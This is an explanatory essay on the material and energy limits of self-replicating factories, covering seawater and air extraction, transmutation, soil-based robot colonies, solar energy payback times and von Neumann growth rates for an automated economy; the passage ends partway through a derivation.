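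Nitrogen and oxygen come from air by liquefaction, a routine industrial process. Carbon is harder to get because a tonne of it requires about 5,600 tonnes of air, or nearly 5 million cubic metres. Companies capture carbon dioxide from air, but still on a small scale. Climeworks designed its Mammoth plant in Iceland, which opened in 2024, to capture up to 36,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, equivalent to 9,800 tonnes of carbon, but the plant captured far less than that in its first year. Typical designs use 5 to 10 gigajoules per tonne of carbon dioxide, or about 18 to 37 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. Removing the oxygen takes at least another 33 megajoules per kilogram. In total, this is more energy than it takes to get carbon from coal or oil, but comparable to the energy needed to make many metals. A large enough population of machines built from carbon would eventually deplete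 the carbon in the air.

### Why copper is so much harder

Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for separating a dilute substance from a mixture. Per mole it is approximately

E = RT ln(1/x)

where R is the gas constant, T is the absolute temperature and x is the substance's share of all the molecules and ions in the mixture. At 25°C, RT is about 2.5 kilojoules per mole. Magnesium has an x of about one in a thousand, which gives 17 kilojoules per mole, or 0.7 megajoules per kilogram. Copper has an x of about 6 in 100 billion. Because the formula depends on the logarithm of x, the result is still only 58 kilojoules per mole, or 0.9 megajoules per kilogram. By this measure copper is hardly harder to extract than magnesium.

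But the plant has to bring the copper and the extraction equipment together. At 0.2 micrograms per kilogram, one kilogram of copper is spread through 5 million tonnes of seawater. Lifting that water by one metre takes 49,000 megajoules, about a thousand times the energy needed to mine and smelt a kilogram of copper from ore, which is some tens of megajoules. Lifting the water that contains a kilogram of magnesium by the same distance takes less than 0.01 megajoules.

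Five cubic kilometres of seawater contain a tonne of copper. The desalination plant at Carlsbad, California, takes in 108 million gallons of seawater a day, containing more than 500 tonnes of magnesium, but would need 33 years to take in a tonne of copper. If the water then has to pass through a fine filter, filtering takes more energy than lifting. Desalination by reverse osmosis uses 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours per tonne of water, and Bardi assumes 1 kilowatt-hour per tonne in his copper example. At Bardi's rate, a kilogram of copper would take 18 million megajoules.

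After the First World War, the chemist Fritz Haber tried to pay Germany's reparations with gold from seawater, but the gold was too dilute. According to Gizmodo, he started from an estimate of 65 milligrams per tonne of seawater, which would have paid for a very large amount of energy. That estimate had been in circulation since 1872, according to 911Metallurgist's *How much Gold in Sea Water*. Haber's survey of the world's waters, begun in 1925, put the concentration about a thousand times lower, and he gave up. His corrected value was still too high. LibreTexts gives about 10 billionths of a gram per tonne, several million times below the estimate he started with.

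A factory could avoid the energy needed for pumping by using ocean currents to move the water. It could hang an adsorbent, a material that binds the desired metal, in a current and collect it later. A current of half a metre per second carries 5 cubic kilometres of water a year through an opening about 18 metres square.

Japanese researchers tried extracting uranium from seawater, where it is about 16 times as concentrated as copper. By Bardi's account, they recovered a few grams of uranium oxide in sea trials in 1996 and 1997. He calculates from their published data that collecting a kilogram of uranium a year takes about 300 kilograms of adsorbent. In the trials, a crane ship lifted the adsorbent out every 20 to 40 days. He estimates from the fuel consumption of fishing fleets that hauling it would use about 40 per cent of the energy a reactor could get from the uranium. That estimate is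 rough, and a fixed installation near the shore might use much less energy than a ship.

The adsorbent is the larger problem for a self-copying factory. It is a plastic, so the factory could make it from plentiful elements. But if uptake falls in proportion to concentration, collecting one tonne of copper a year would take about 4,800 tonnes of adsorbent. A 100-tonne factory that was only 1 per cent copper would have to make 48 times its own weight in adsorbent to copy itself once a year. It could instead leave a smaller amount in the water for decades, but it would then take decades to double.

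Seaweed might do better, since it makes its own adsorbent. PNNL reports that seaweed concentrates some useful elements to a million times their level in the surrounding water. If a suitable species concentrated copper that much, 5,000 tonnes of seaweed would contain a tonne of it. Growing that much seaweed is farming on an ordinary scale, but the factory would still have to dry or digest the crop and separate the metal.

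Recycling can't supply the metal for a growing population of factories, because each doubling takes as much new metal as all the existing factories contain. Bardi thinks seawater could supply lithium indefinitely to an economy that recycled 99 per cent of it, but that is because the sea would only have to replace the losses. The whole ocean holds about 270 million tonnes of copper, roughly 17 years of mine production at the 2007 rate.

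### Machines without iron or copper

The alternative is to design machines that hardly use the scarce metals. Seawater and air can easily supply two of the electrical materials on Moore's list, the conductor and the insulator.

Magnesium conducts electricity about 38 per cent as well as copper, so a magnesium wire needs 2.6 times the cross-section for the same resistance, though it would still weigh only half as much. Overhead lines could be thicker, but a motor has limited room for its windings, and magnesium is hard to draw into fine wire because it cracks when bent cold. Sodium conducts almost as well as magnesium, and American utilities tried sodium cables sheathed in polyethylene in the 1960s. However, sodium reacts violently with water, which is a serious drawback for a factory on a beach. The best carbon nanotube fibres reach about a sixth of copper's conductivity, while ordinary carbon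 fibre reaches about a thousandth. Plastics made from carbon, hydrogen and chlorine would insulate any of these conductors.

The main gap is in magnetic materials, because nearly all practical ones contain iron, cobalt or nickel. A motor can run without them, but iron concentrates the magnetic field. A typical motor has a field of around 1 tesla where the rotor meets the stator, while coils of similar size in air might produce 0.1 tesla. The force on a wire is proportional to the field, so a motor without iron would give about a tenth of the force for the same current in the rotor. To do the same work, it would have to be several times larger, run faster through gears, or use more power.

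Electrostatic motors use the attraction between electric charges instead of magnetism. Their force is limited because air breaks down and sparks at about 3 million volts per metre. An electric field of that strength stores 40 joules per cubic metre, compared with 400,000 for a magnetic field of 1 tesla, so the available force per unit of surface is also 10,000 times smaller. Very narrow gaps, a vacuum or compressed gas would allow stronger fields. Plastic hydraulic cylinders might be simpler for slow, heavy movements, though something would still have to drive the pump.

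Structures are easier to make from air and seawater. Grant notes in *Magnesium as the Metal of Dematerialization* that common magnesium alloys are easy to cast, a third lighter than aluminium and three to four times lighter than steel. He has a commercial interest, since his company, Magrathea, intends to sell seawater magnesium, but he concedes that the metal cannot replace steel and aluminium in some uses. The common casting alloys also contain about 9 per cent aluminium, which a seawater factory would have to replace with something like calcium, silicon or lithium. Magnesium loses strength at temperatures that steel easily withstands, and salt water corrodes it. Carbon fibre in a plastic resin is stronger for its weight, but it needs long, hot processing and is difficult to recycle into new parts of equal quality.

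The elements in the table also make some good materials for other components. Magnesium oxide melts at about 2,800°C and already lines industrial furnaces. Silicon nitride makes excellent bearing balls. Boron carbide and silicon carbide are hard enough to grind or cut almost anything the factory would contain. Producing a tonne of silicon requires 360,000 tonnes of seawater. Lifting that water one metre takes only 3.5 megajoules per kilogram of silicon, but pushing it through fine membranes would take a thousand times more energy.

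Chemistry does not rule out a factory made of magnesium, carbon, plastic and ceramic. It would be bulky and sensitive to heat, and its motors would be weak. Each of these weaknesses means the factory needs more material to do the same work, so it would take longer to double. No one seems to have produced a design complete enough to calculate how much longer. Dow's Freeport plant is not an example of such a factory, because Dow built it with steel and copper from elsewhere.

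### Making the missing elements

A factory could also try to make its missing elements from other elements, by nuclear transmutation. The most obvious tool is the fusion of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Each reaction releases 17.6 million electronvolts of energy and one fast neutron, which can change the nucleus it strikes.

Suppose every neutron produced one atom of copper. A tonne of copper contains 9.5 × 10²⁷ atoms, so the fusion reactions needed to make it would release about 27 petajoules of heat. A fusion reactor with a thermal output of one gigawatt would take ten months to produce that tonne. The heat released comes to about 27 million megajoules per kilogram, close to the energy needed to filter copper out of seawater on Bardi's assumption. The reactor releases this energy instead of consuming it, so the factory could use or sell some of it. But the factory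 would have to build a power station to get about one tonne of copper a year, and each copy of the factory would need its own.

The most developed proposal of this kind is for making gold. *Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons* (Rutkowski, Harter and Parisi, 2025), a paper from the San Francisco company Marathon Fusion, proposes surrounding a fusion reactor with mercury-198, which makes up a tenth of natural mercury. A fast neutron from the reactor knocks another neutron out of the mercury nucleus, leaving mercury-197, which decays into ordinary gold with a half-life of 64 hours.

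The scheme depends on the second neutron. A fusion reactor has to replace the tritium it burns by letting neutrons strike lithium. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and yields only one neutron, so a reactor that used all its neutrons for transmutation would run out of fuel. The mercury reaction absorbs one neutron and releases two. In the company's computer simulations, a 1,500-megawatt (thermal) reactor made 2,953 kilograms of gold a year, about 2 tonnes per gigawatt, while breeding 1.19 tritium nuclei for each one it burned.

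That reactor would contain 622 tonnes of mercury-198 and convert less than half a per cent of it each year. To extract the first load from seawater, a factory would have to process more than 3 per cent of the world's ocean. The gold would be slightly radioactive. Rutkowski and colleagues calculate that it would have to be stored for about 14 years before American rules allowed it to be shipped without a radioactive label, and for nearly 18 before an ounce was less radioactive than a banana.

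*Self-subsidizing Mercury Remediation with Fusion Reactors* (Parisi and Azad, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, finds that a much more intense stream of neutrons could also convert the heavier mercury isotopes, one step at a time. Making gold from natural mercury would then take about 3.6 neutrons per atom, so one neutron per atom is optimistic even in a favourable case.

The scheme works only because mercury sits next to gold in the periodic table. Copper's neighbours, nickel and zinc, are both nearly absent from seawater. To make iron from an element abundant in seawater, a factory might start with calcium-40 and add 16 neutrons, waiting for radioactive decays along the way. Even if no neutrons were wasted, a tonne of iron would take about 15 years of a one-gigawatt reactor's output, and these reactions absorb neutrons without releasing any. Transmutation could conceivably provide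 a few grams of a rare element, but it is hopeless as a source of structural metal.

### Adding ordinary dirt

Factories could get their materials far more easily from the ground. In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt published a design for a self-copying industry whose inputs would be air, sunlight and desert topsoil. It would consist of a large field of solar cells and a colony of small specialised robots, which they called auxons, from the Greek for "to grow". Freitas and Merkle describe the robots as 10 to 30 centimetres long and running on a grid of electrified ceramic track, with about one robot for every 10 square metres. Some would dig, some would carry soil to the furnaces, and others would make parts or assemble them.

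*Robot, Build Thyself*, a 1995 magazine article by Thomas Bass, describes a cycle for separating the ten most common elements in soil using only those same elements. The cycle is meant to avoid every substance in short supply, including the fluoride mineral that aluminium smelters use to lower the melting point of their ore. Furnaces heat the soil with silicon, which takes the oxygen from iron, sodium, potassium and magnesium and turns into quartz. Carbon then takes the oxygen from the quartz, producing silicon again and carbon monoxide. Hydrogen converts the carbon monoxide back into carbon and water, and electricity splits the water to recover the hydrogen. Carbon also frees the aluminium, at the highest temperatures.

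After a starting charge of silicon and carbon, the cycle regenerates its own chemicals. Industry has used each step individually at some point. Reynolds Metals built a pilot plant that made aluminium with carbon, which worked but cost too much. Lackner and Wendt argued that the cost of heat would matter less to a colony with its own expanding supply of solar power.

They expected the colony to double every three to six months. Bass reports that a colony the size of a football field, doubling every six months, could cover the continent in ten years, but twenty doublings would bring it to only about 5,600 square kilometres, roughly the size of Delaware. Covering North America would take about 16 years at that rate, or ten years with a doubling time of under four months. The difference hardly affects the principle, but such forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time, which nobody has tested.

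Freitas and Merkle credit the design with a limited form of closure, since all its process chemicals come from the ten elements, but object that the design does not establish closure for the machines. Lackner and Wendt listed what the soil contains, but not what the auxons, crucibles, conveyors, high-temperature sensors and chip plant would be made of. This omission is serious because sensors and chips often need rarer elements.

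The furnaces would run at up to 2,300°C, and Lackner and Wendt admitted that hydrogen leaks easily at such temperatures. Freitas and Merkle add that it could explode in the Earth's oxygen-rich air. Other designs, including NASA's lunar factory, would dissolve the soil in hydrofluoric acid instead. This works at lower temperatures, needs less insulation and leaves fewer impurities in the products, but it requires fluorine, which is hard to find in a desert. A coastal factory could extract fluorine from seawater, using 770,000 tonnes of water for each tonne. After that, it would need more only to replace losses and supply each new copy.

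For most purposes, using soil solves the worst problems of a seawater factory. If soil is 5 per cent iron, 20 tonnes of it contain a tonne of iron, whereas it takes 33 billion tonnes of seawater to supply as much. With iron, the factory can make ordinary motors and transformers. Soil also supplies aluminium, which makes better wire than magnesium and needs only 1.6 times the cross-section of copper for the same resistance. But the factory then needs excavators and much hotter furnaces, and it produces a lot of waste.

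Seawater can also supply the chemicals for treating rock. PNNL researchers used electricity to make acid from seawater and found that it leached nickel from olivine, a common green mineral, 37 per cent more effectively than commercial hydrochloric acid. Copper is still hard to obtain, but average crustal rock contains around 50 parts per million, so a tonne of copper would take about 20,000 tonnes of rock, which a small quarry can dig in a few weeks.

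## How quickly could the energy supply copy itself?

A factory that does its own mining, smelting and machining must also supply its own energy. If it runs on sunlight alone, its existing panels must generate the electricity to make every new panel, which limits its growth even if everything else goes well. "Cheap power", the fourth part of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), calculates that limit.

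Embodied energy is the energy needed to make a material or product from raw resources. A solar panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to deliver as much energy as its embodied energy. In Binder's example, a panel that takes 100 megajoules to build and delivers 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days.

A field of such panels produces a tenth of its own embodied energy each day. If all of that energy goes into making more panels, the field can grow by at most a tenth a day. In general, the growth rate cannot exceed 1/T, where T is the energy payback time. New panels add to the output as soon as they are in place, so growth compounds, and the shortest possible doubling time is T × ln 2, or about 0.69 T. For a payback time of ten days, that is just under seven days. The field could grow faster only with energy from another source, such as a grid connection or a stock of fuel.

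Today's silicon systems take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them, depending on location, according to Philipps and Warmuth's *Photovoltaics Report* (2026). An earlier edition, summarised in pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021), gave 0.44 years for a rooftop system in India and 1.42 years for one in Canada. The number of such panels could therefore double no faster than about every four months in India and every year in Canada.

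Even these figures may be too favourable for a self-contained factory. The usual convention is to count each megajoule of solar electricity as the two or three megajoules of fuel that a power station would have burned to produce it. A factory without a power station saves no fuel, and it also has to heat its furnaces with electricity. Binder therefore counts only the electricity that the panels deliver.

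### Why a fast replicator has to be thin

Moore noticed in 1956 that a larger solar-powered machine takes longer to collect the energy needed to copy itself. The energy needed to make a machine is proportional to its mass, and so roughly to the cube of its length, but the sunlight it receives is proportional to its area, the square of its length. A machine twice as long in every direction needs eight times the energy but collects only four times as much sunlight, so it takes twice as long to copy itself. Moore concluded that an artificial plant "should be small, or at least very thin". He pointed out that algae on a pond double in less than a week, while a sequoia may take centuries.

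For a flat sheet, the payback time is

T = d × h × ε / p

where d is the density, h the thickness, ε the embodied energy per kilogram and p the power delivered per square metre. Width doesn't appear in the formula, so the sheet can be as wide as its builders like. Suppose it has the density of water, takes 40 megajoules per kilogram to make and delivers 40 watts per square metre. If it is a metre thick, it pays back in 32 years. At one centimetre it takes 116 days, and at a tenth of a millimetre only 28 hours.

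A heavy factory can still gather the energy to copy itself quickly if its panels cover enough area. At the same 40 megajoules per kilogram, a 100-tonne factory takes 4 million megajoules to build. Gathering that much energy in a year takes about 3,200 square metres of panel. Gathering it in ten days takes nearly 12 hectares, but at 100 grams per square metre those panels would weigh only about 12 tonnes.

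### Why electricity is the slowest sector

Binder first asks which industries would hold back an automated economy that used present methods. He starts from American input-output tables for 2017, which record what each industry buys from every other. He replaces workers with robots and computers, runs the factories at the high rates of a national emergency and removes equipment that exists only to serve workers. He then calculates how long each industry would need to produce enough output to replace its own capital, including everything it needs indirectly. Converted to days, some of the results are:

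| Industry | Present energy sources | Electrified, with solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 | 4 |
| Electricity generation | 30 | 572 |
| Machine tools | 29 | 29 |
| Iron and steel | 18 | 19 |
| Computing | 10 | 10 |

Solar electricity has a payback time of 572 days (1.6 years), about twenty times that of machine tools, the next slowest industry. Nearly all the energy a solar field requires is used before it delivers any, whereas a gas-fired power station consumes its fuel as it runs. With this payback time, solar generation could double no faster than every 13 months.

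Fossil fuels would allow faster growth for a while, but they are finite and would release vast amounts of carbon dioxide. Binder considers wind and hydropower too limited in scale, and nuclear plants too slow to build. He therefore asks how far engineers could shorten the time a solar installation takes to generate the energy used to build it.

Reducing the energy per kilogram of material would help only a little. Thermodynamics sets a minimum for each material, the Gibbs free energy of synthesis, which for most materials is a few to a few tens of megajoules per kilogram. The best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice this minimum. Designers have much more freedom over how much material they use.

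### A panel like plastic mulch

Most of a silicon panel's mass is there to help it survive decades outdoors. In a system that doubles every few weeks, most panels are young at any given time, so Binder designs for one year of service instead of 25. His panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, similar to the sheeting that farmers lay over soil. Machines would unroll it over the ground and fasten it with steel staples.

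The film captures light with two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light very strongly. Each layer is half a micrometre thick and made from lead, tin, iodine and a little caesium. The upper layer captures visible light, and the lower one captures the near-infrared light that passes through. Together they account for only about 5 of the film's 100 grams per square metre, and polymer sheets make up most of the rest. The film's embodied energy is about 4.1 megajoules per square metre. The polymer sheets account for nearly half of this, and the thin aluminium oxide barriers that keep moisture away from the perovskite account for another 1.2 megajoules.

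A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre averaged over day and night. The panel would convert 25 per cent of this, and dust, heat and other losses would leave 80 per cent of the result:

200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts per square metre

At 40 watts, the panel takes 28 hours to generate the 4.1 megajoules needed to make it. The copper cables that collect the current and the converter that raises its voltage add 1.9 megajoules per square metre, extending the time to 1.7 days.

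The goal of fast copying changes the converter's design. A modern converter would use silicon carbide switches, but good silicon carbide crystals grow slowly. Binder chooses ordinary silicon instead, although this makes the converter's iron core 2.7 times heavier.

### Batteries, power lines and factories

Running at night requires storage, which takes a lot of energy to make. The strength of a material's chemical bonds limits how much energy it can store and also determines how much energy it takes to produce. A battery therefore usually takes far more energy to make than it can store, unless its main ingredient requires almost no energy to obtain. Binder uses iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into metal when they charge and let it rust when they discharge. Making them would take 3.8 megajoules for each megajoule they can deliver, and they would return only about 55 per cent of the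 electricity put into them. Even so, they raise a local system's energy payback time to only 4.3 days.

Transmitting the power over 1,000 kilometres, with aluminium wire and steel towers, raises the payback time to about 12 days without storage, or 10 with it. Storage helps at this distance because a line that carries steady power needs much less metal than one built to carry the midday peak.

The simple payback calculation also leaves out when the energy is used. In a system growing at rate λ, energy used t days before a panel starts work could have gone into other panels that would already be producing, so it should count e^(λt) times as much. At a growth rate of 0.1 per day, energy used ten days early counts 2.7 times as much. Even if all the plants stood side by side, the average delay between using the energy and the panel starting work would be around two days, much of it the wait for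 sunrise after crews lay out a new field. This delay alone roughly halves the maximum growth rate of the simplest design.

The factories that make the panels have an even larger effect. Binder gives the example of an aluminium smelting cell that takes 2.6 million megajoules to build. The metal it produces in a year embodies 62 million megajoules, so its output matches the energy used to build it after 16 days. In a stable economy the cell would run for years, and that initial energy would hardly matter. But when an economy grows at rate λ, the average age of its equipment is only 1/λ, so the energy used to build each factory is spread over much less output.

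If T₀ is the payback time with free factories, the full payback time is

T = T₀ + λK

K is a sum over all 36 processes that build the solar grid. For each process, Binder multiplies the days it adds directly to the payback time by the days its plant must run to use as much energy as went into building the plant. Faster growth increases the energy needed for factories, which lengthens the payback time T. Because λ cannot exceed 1/T, this in turn slows growth. Setting λ equal to 1/T gives the quadratic equation Kλ² + T₀λ = 1, whose positive solution is the maximum growth rate.

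For the 1,000-kilometre system with storage, T₀ is 10.4 days and K is 154 square days. This gives a growth rate of about 0.054 per day, or a doubling time of 13 days. For the simplest design, the factories add eight days to a payback time of under two days, so making the panels even thinner would barely help. The table gives the shortest doubling time, in days, at each stage of the calculation.

| Design | Payback time | Doubling with free factories and no delays | With factories | With factories and delays |
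|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, no storage | 1.7 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Local, with storage | 4.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 | 8.5 | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 | 7.2 | 13 | 16 |

Some very short energy payback times in the older literature leave out the energy needed to build the factory. Freitas and Merkle describe a 1998 proposal for a lunar rover weighing 300 to 400 kilograms that would evaporate material from the soil with concentrated sunlight and deposit it as solar cells. It would use about 300 watt-hours of electricity to make 25 watts of cells, a payback time of 10 to 12 hours. That figure excludes the sunlight used to evaporate the material and the energy needed to build another rover.

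### How much depends on the assumptions

Binder used the AI model Claude to design the lightest plausible version of each plant and estimate how long it would take to build. Most would take two or three weeks. The hottest, such as the aluminium cell, would take up to five because their linings crack if they heat up too quickly. Ordinary smelters take years to plan and build, so these estimates need testing. But even if every plant took a year to build and everything else stayed the same, the doubling time would rise only from 16 days to about seven weeks.

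He also repeated the calculation with the heavier factories of today's economy. Excluding construction delays, the doubling time for the 1,000-kilometre system with storage rose from 13 days to 32. Transport has a smaller effect. With twelve days of delay at every link in the supply chain, the four designs would still double in about a month or less.

Real plastic solar cells give a less encouraging comparison. *Solar cells with one-day energy payback* (Espinosa, Hösel and colleagues, 2012) calculated that polymer cells without scarce elements could generate as much energy as was used to make them in about a day. *Rise to power* (Krebs, Espinosa and colleagues, 2014) reported an energy payback time of 277 days for a polymer-film solar park that several of the same researchers had built in Denmark, and estimated 180 days for such a park in southern Spain.

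Espinosa, Hösel and colleagues (2014) give enough detail in *Large scale deployment of polymer solar cells* to explain the difference. They also assumed that their film would last one year, but it took 42 megajoules per square metre to make, ten times as much as Binder's. It converted only 0.8 per cent of the light falling on its total area, which in southern European sunshine gives an average of 1.2 watts per square metre, compared with Binder's 40. By Binder's method of counting, the film alone would take about 13 months to generate the energy used to make it. If it were as efficient as Binder's but still took 42 megajoules per square metre to make, it would take 12 days.

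Most of the gap is therefore in efficiency, and solar cells have become much more efficient since then. Philipps and Warmuth report 26.9 per cent for the best perovskite cells in the laboratory and just under 25 per cent for commercial silicon modules. But Binder needs 25 per cent from a very light film that is made in enormous quantities and left outdoors for a year. Nobody yet produces perovskite tandem panels at close to that scale.

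Shorter-lived panels would do little harm while the system was growing. If the fleet doubled every 16 days and panels lasted only three months, the capacity lost each day would be about 2 per cent of the capacity installed. Lifetime matters more when growth stops, because a fleet with one-year panels and a ten-day payback time would then spend about 3 per cent of its electricity on replacements and have to collect and remake all its plastic every year.

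The battery has a similar weakness. Its air electrode relies on a catalyst of iron, nitrogen and carbon that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, though the design needs it to last a full year. Binder calls this the biggest open assumption in the storage design, but expects simpler catalysts to reduce efficiency only from 55 to about 50 per cent.

Scarce elements could stop this panel design much sooner. Known caesium reserves are at most 190,000 tonnes, enough for about 60 terawatts of these panels, while the world now uses about 18. At one doubling every 16 days, growth from 18 to 60 terawatts would take four weeks. Binder thinks panels without caesium should be possible. Iodine reserves would run out before 100 terawatts, although seawater contains far more. Tin would become a constraint at around 1,000 terawatts, and copper only after panels covered most of the land. Even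 where reserves are sufficient, mines would have to expand as fast as the panels.

The scenario also assumes as many robots as the work requires. Binder estimates installation energy by imagining a one-kilowatt robot that works the same hours as a human crew, and finds it negligible. Building the robots takes more energy, since the installation fleet has to work for 242 days before it has handled as much energy as went into building it. In a comment on the series, Binder (posting as djbinder) says he assumes the research needed for AI and robot workers is already complete. He is estimating how fast equipment designed for growth could multiply, not how fast today's equipment could.

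All these doubling times are lower limits, and they apply only to the energy supply. The calculation includes the energy needed to build the factories, but not the additional machine tools, robots and chips needed to equip them. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but complex machinery might. In his article on the industrial explosion, he estimates a doubling time of about a year for the whole economy with present production methods. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that such analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That is fair, because a lower limit on doubling time doesn't predict how fast the economy will actually grow.

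### Making the panels beside the sea

A self-contained coastal factory would have an advantage over a national grid because it could put its panels next to its furnaces. The local designs in the table would then apply, with doubling times of 9 or 10 days. The factory might do without batteries, since the local design without storage doubles slightly faster. But smelting cells can freeze solid if they lose power overnight, so the factory would need a way to keep them hot.

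The main difficulty would be materials. The plastics in Binder's design use carbon from coal, oil or gas. A factory using only air and seawater would have to make them from captured carbon dioxide and hydrogen. The film contains about 68 grams of polymer per square metre, and making it this way would take at least 4 to 5 megajoules, compared with 1.9 in the original design. The panel would then take about two days to generate the energy used to make it, instead of just over one. Because the film is so thin, it can use materials that take a lot of energy to make, provided their elements are plentiful.

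The cables and converter contain about 24 grams of copper per square metre of panel. Raising the seawater that holds this much copper by one metre would take about 1,150 megajoules, nearly 300 times the energy embodied in the panel, and would increase the payback time from under two days to 11 months. Magnesium wire would avoid this problem. About 12 grams would have the same resistance as the copper, and producing it would add less than 4 megajoules even at 300 megajoules per kilogram, roughly what magnesium takes today. The iron in the converter's core and in the batteries has no such substitute, so the factory would have to mine it.

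Lackner and Wendt kept their desert colony largely to common elements for the same reason. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, they warned that processing much extra material "would drastically inflate the energy requirements" and slow the colony's growth. Perovskite panels don't suit this approach because their lead and tin are even scarcer in seawater than copper. Organic solar cells, which absorb light with carbon compounds, suit it much better. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *Data sheet Sustainable Solar Solution* projects a payback time of a few days for cells with only about 0.1 grams of semiconductor per square metre. The Danish park used organic cells, but they had silver electrodes, which a seawater factory would have to replace with something like carbon.

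If the factory spread onto the water, its panels would also have to float. Espinosa and colleagues tested floating panels by putting their film inside inflated polyethylene tubes and tying them to a pier in a Danish fjord. The modules were only 0.6 per cent efficient on their active area, less than half of what the team had assumed, which they blamed on rough handling during installation. They expected waves and wind to be the most serious problem for larger versions, because the film must not bend or crumple. Making the tubes and their fittings took 46 megajoules per square metre of film, slightly more than making the film itself. If the same tubes held Binder's much lighter and more efficient panel, the payback time of the local design would rise from 1.7 days to about 15.

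## How quickly could the whole system double?

A self-copying system has to reproduce its mines, furnaces, machine tools, robots and chip plants as well as its solar panels. These all depend on one another's products. Economists have a method for calculating how fast such a set of industries can grow together.

The method starts from input-output tables, which Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, according to Binder. In the United States, the Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis assembles the tables. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, show how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to forecast how much steel the country would need in 1950, and his forecast was accurate to within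 a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how quickly industry could prepare for war.

The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it.

### An economy with two goods

Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, and the machines need no human workers. Each machine in the steel mill produces 10 tonnes of steel a year. Each machine in the workshop uses 10 tonnes of steel a year to build one new machine. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

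Building one machine a year therefore occupies two machines, one in the workshop and one in the mill. If the economy has 100 machines and divides them equally between the two, it builds 50 a year. Ten of these replace worn-out machines and 40 add to the stock, so the growth rate is 0.4 per year. If new machines start work as soon as they are finished, the doubling time is ln 2 / 0.4, or about 1.7 years.

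Growth depends heavily on how the machines are divided between mill and workshop. With 90 machines in the workshop and 10 in the mill, there is only enough steel for 10 new machines a year. These just replace the ones that wear out, so the economy doesn't grow.

Longer working hours also speed up growth. If every machine runs for twice as long each day, the evenly divided economy builds 100 machines a year instead of 50. The growth rate rises from 0.4 to 0.9 per year if machines wear out with age, or to 0.8 if they wear out with use.

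For any number of goods, the condition for steady growth is

(I − A − D)x = λBx

Here x lists how much each industry produces in a year, and λ is the growth rate. The tables A, B and D show what an industry needs per unit of yearly output. A gives the goods it uses up, B the equipment it must hold, and D the goods that replace worn-out equipment. I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged.

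The left side is what remains of each good after production and replacement. The right side is what the economy needs to enlarge every industry's equipment at the rate λ. The von Neumann growth rate is the largest λ for which some mix of non-negative outputs satisfies the equation. This λ is an eigenvalue, and the matching x gives the mix of industries that grows fastest. In the example, that mix is 10 tonnes of steel for every machine.

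### Today's methods without workers

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this calculation to 398 sectors of the American economy in 2017. In this scenario, production methods stay the same, but robots and computers do all the work. If their labour cost nothing and plants kept their current hours, the economy could grow at 0.61 per year, doubling in 1.1 years. If plants ran national-emergency hours, stopping only for necessary maintenance, the economy would double in about ten months. If every plant ran every hour of the week, the economy would double in six months.

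Robots and computers cost surprisingly little. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000. If it works around the clock at tasks worth $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. A $425,000 share of a data centre would replace about 130 workers, based on a central estimate of how much computing power it takes to match a human brain. Plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

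At emergency hours, these costs reduce growth only from 0.85 to 0.79 per year. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, growth falls to 0.46 per year and the economy doubles in 1.5 years. In a reply to readers, djbinder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth substantially, though he expects them to fall quickly. He also doubts that chip production would be a bottleneck, because it accounts for a small share of the equipment. However, he had not examined it in detail, and he says a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector.

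The table shows how the doubling time, in years, changes as the calculation includes more obstacles. Each row also includes the ones above it.

| Included in the calculation | Emergency hours | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.2 | 0.73 |
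| Consumption | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects an automated economy to run between these two schedules. Without consumption, it would then double in nine months to 1.2 years.

Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Investing more would not help much, since there would be nobody to operate the extra factories, but robots remove that limit. They also change the mix of products that gives the fastest growth. Machinery rises from 1 to 17 per cent of output and basic metals from 0.6 to nearly 7 per cent, while robots themselves account for only 1.4 per cent.

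How much people would consume is harder to predict than how much machines can produce. The last row of the table uses a standard economic model in which a planner weighs consumption now against greater consumption later. In a simpler case, where the economy reinvests half its output, Binder finds a doubling time of 20 months. Competition might push reinvestment higher. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 per year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvested only half, the other would produce more than twice as much after two years.

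The result is not peculiar to the United States. A calculation that uses less detailed data and treats labour as free gives doubling times of 1.3 years for the United States and between one year (France) and 1.8 years (Germany) for most other rich countries. But these countries use similar technology and trade with one another, so their doubling times are weak evidence about whether a much smaller or more isolated system could double as quickly.

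### Why delays matter more as growth speeds up

A factory under construction uses steel and machinery but produces nothing. This construction lag hardly matters in an economy that grows by 2 per cent a year, but it matters much more in one that doubles every year, because the same materials could have gone into equipment that would already be producing more equipment.

Suppose an economy would grow at rate a if new equipment started work immediately, but every item takes τ years to enter service. The equipment that enters service today comes from the output of τ years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of exp(−λτ). Ignoring wear, the growth rate is therefore

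λ = a·exp(−λτ)

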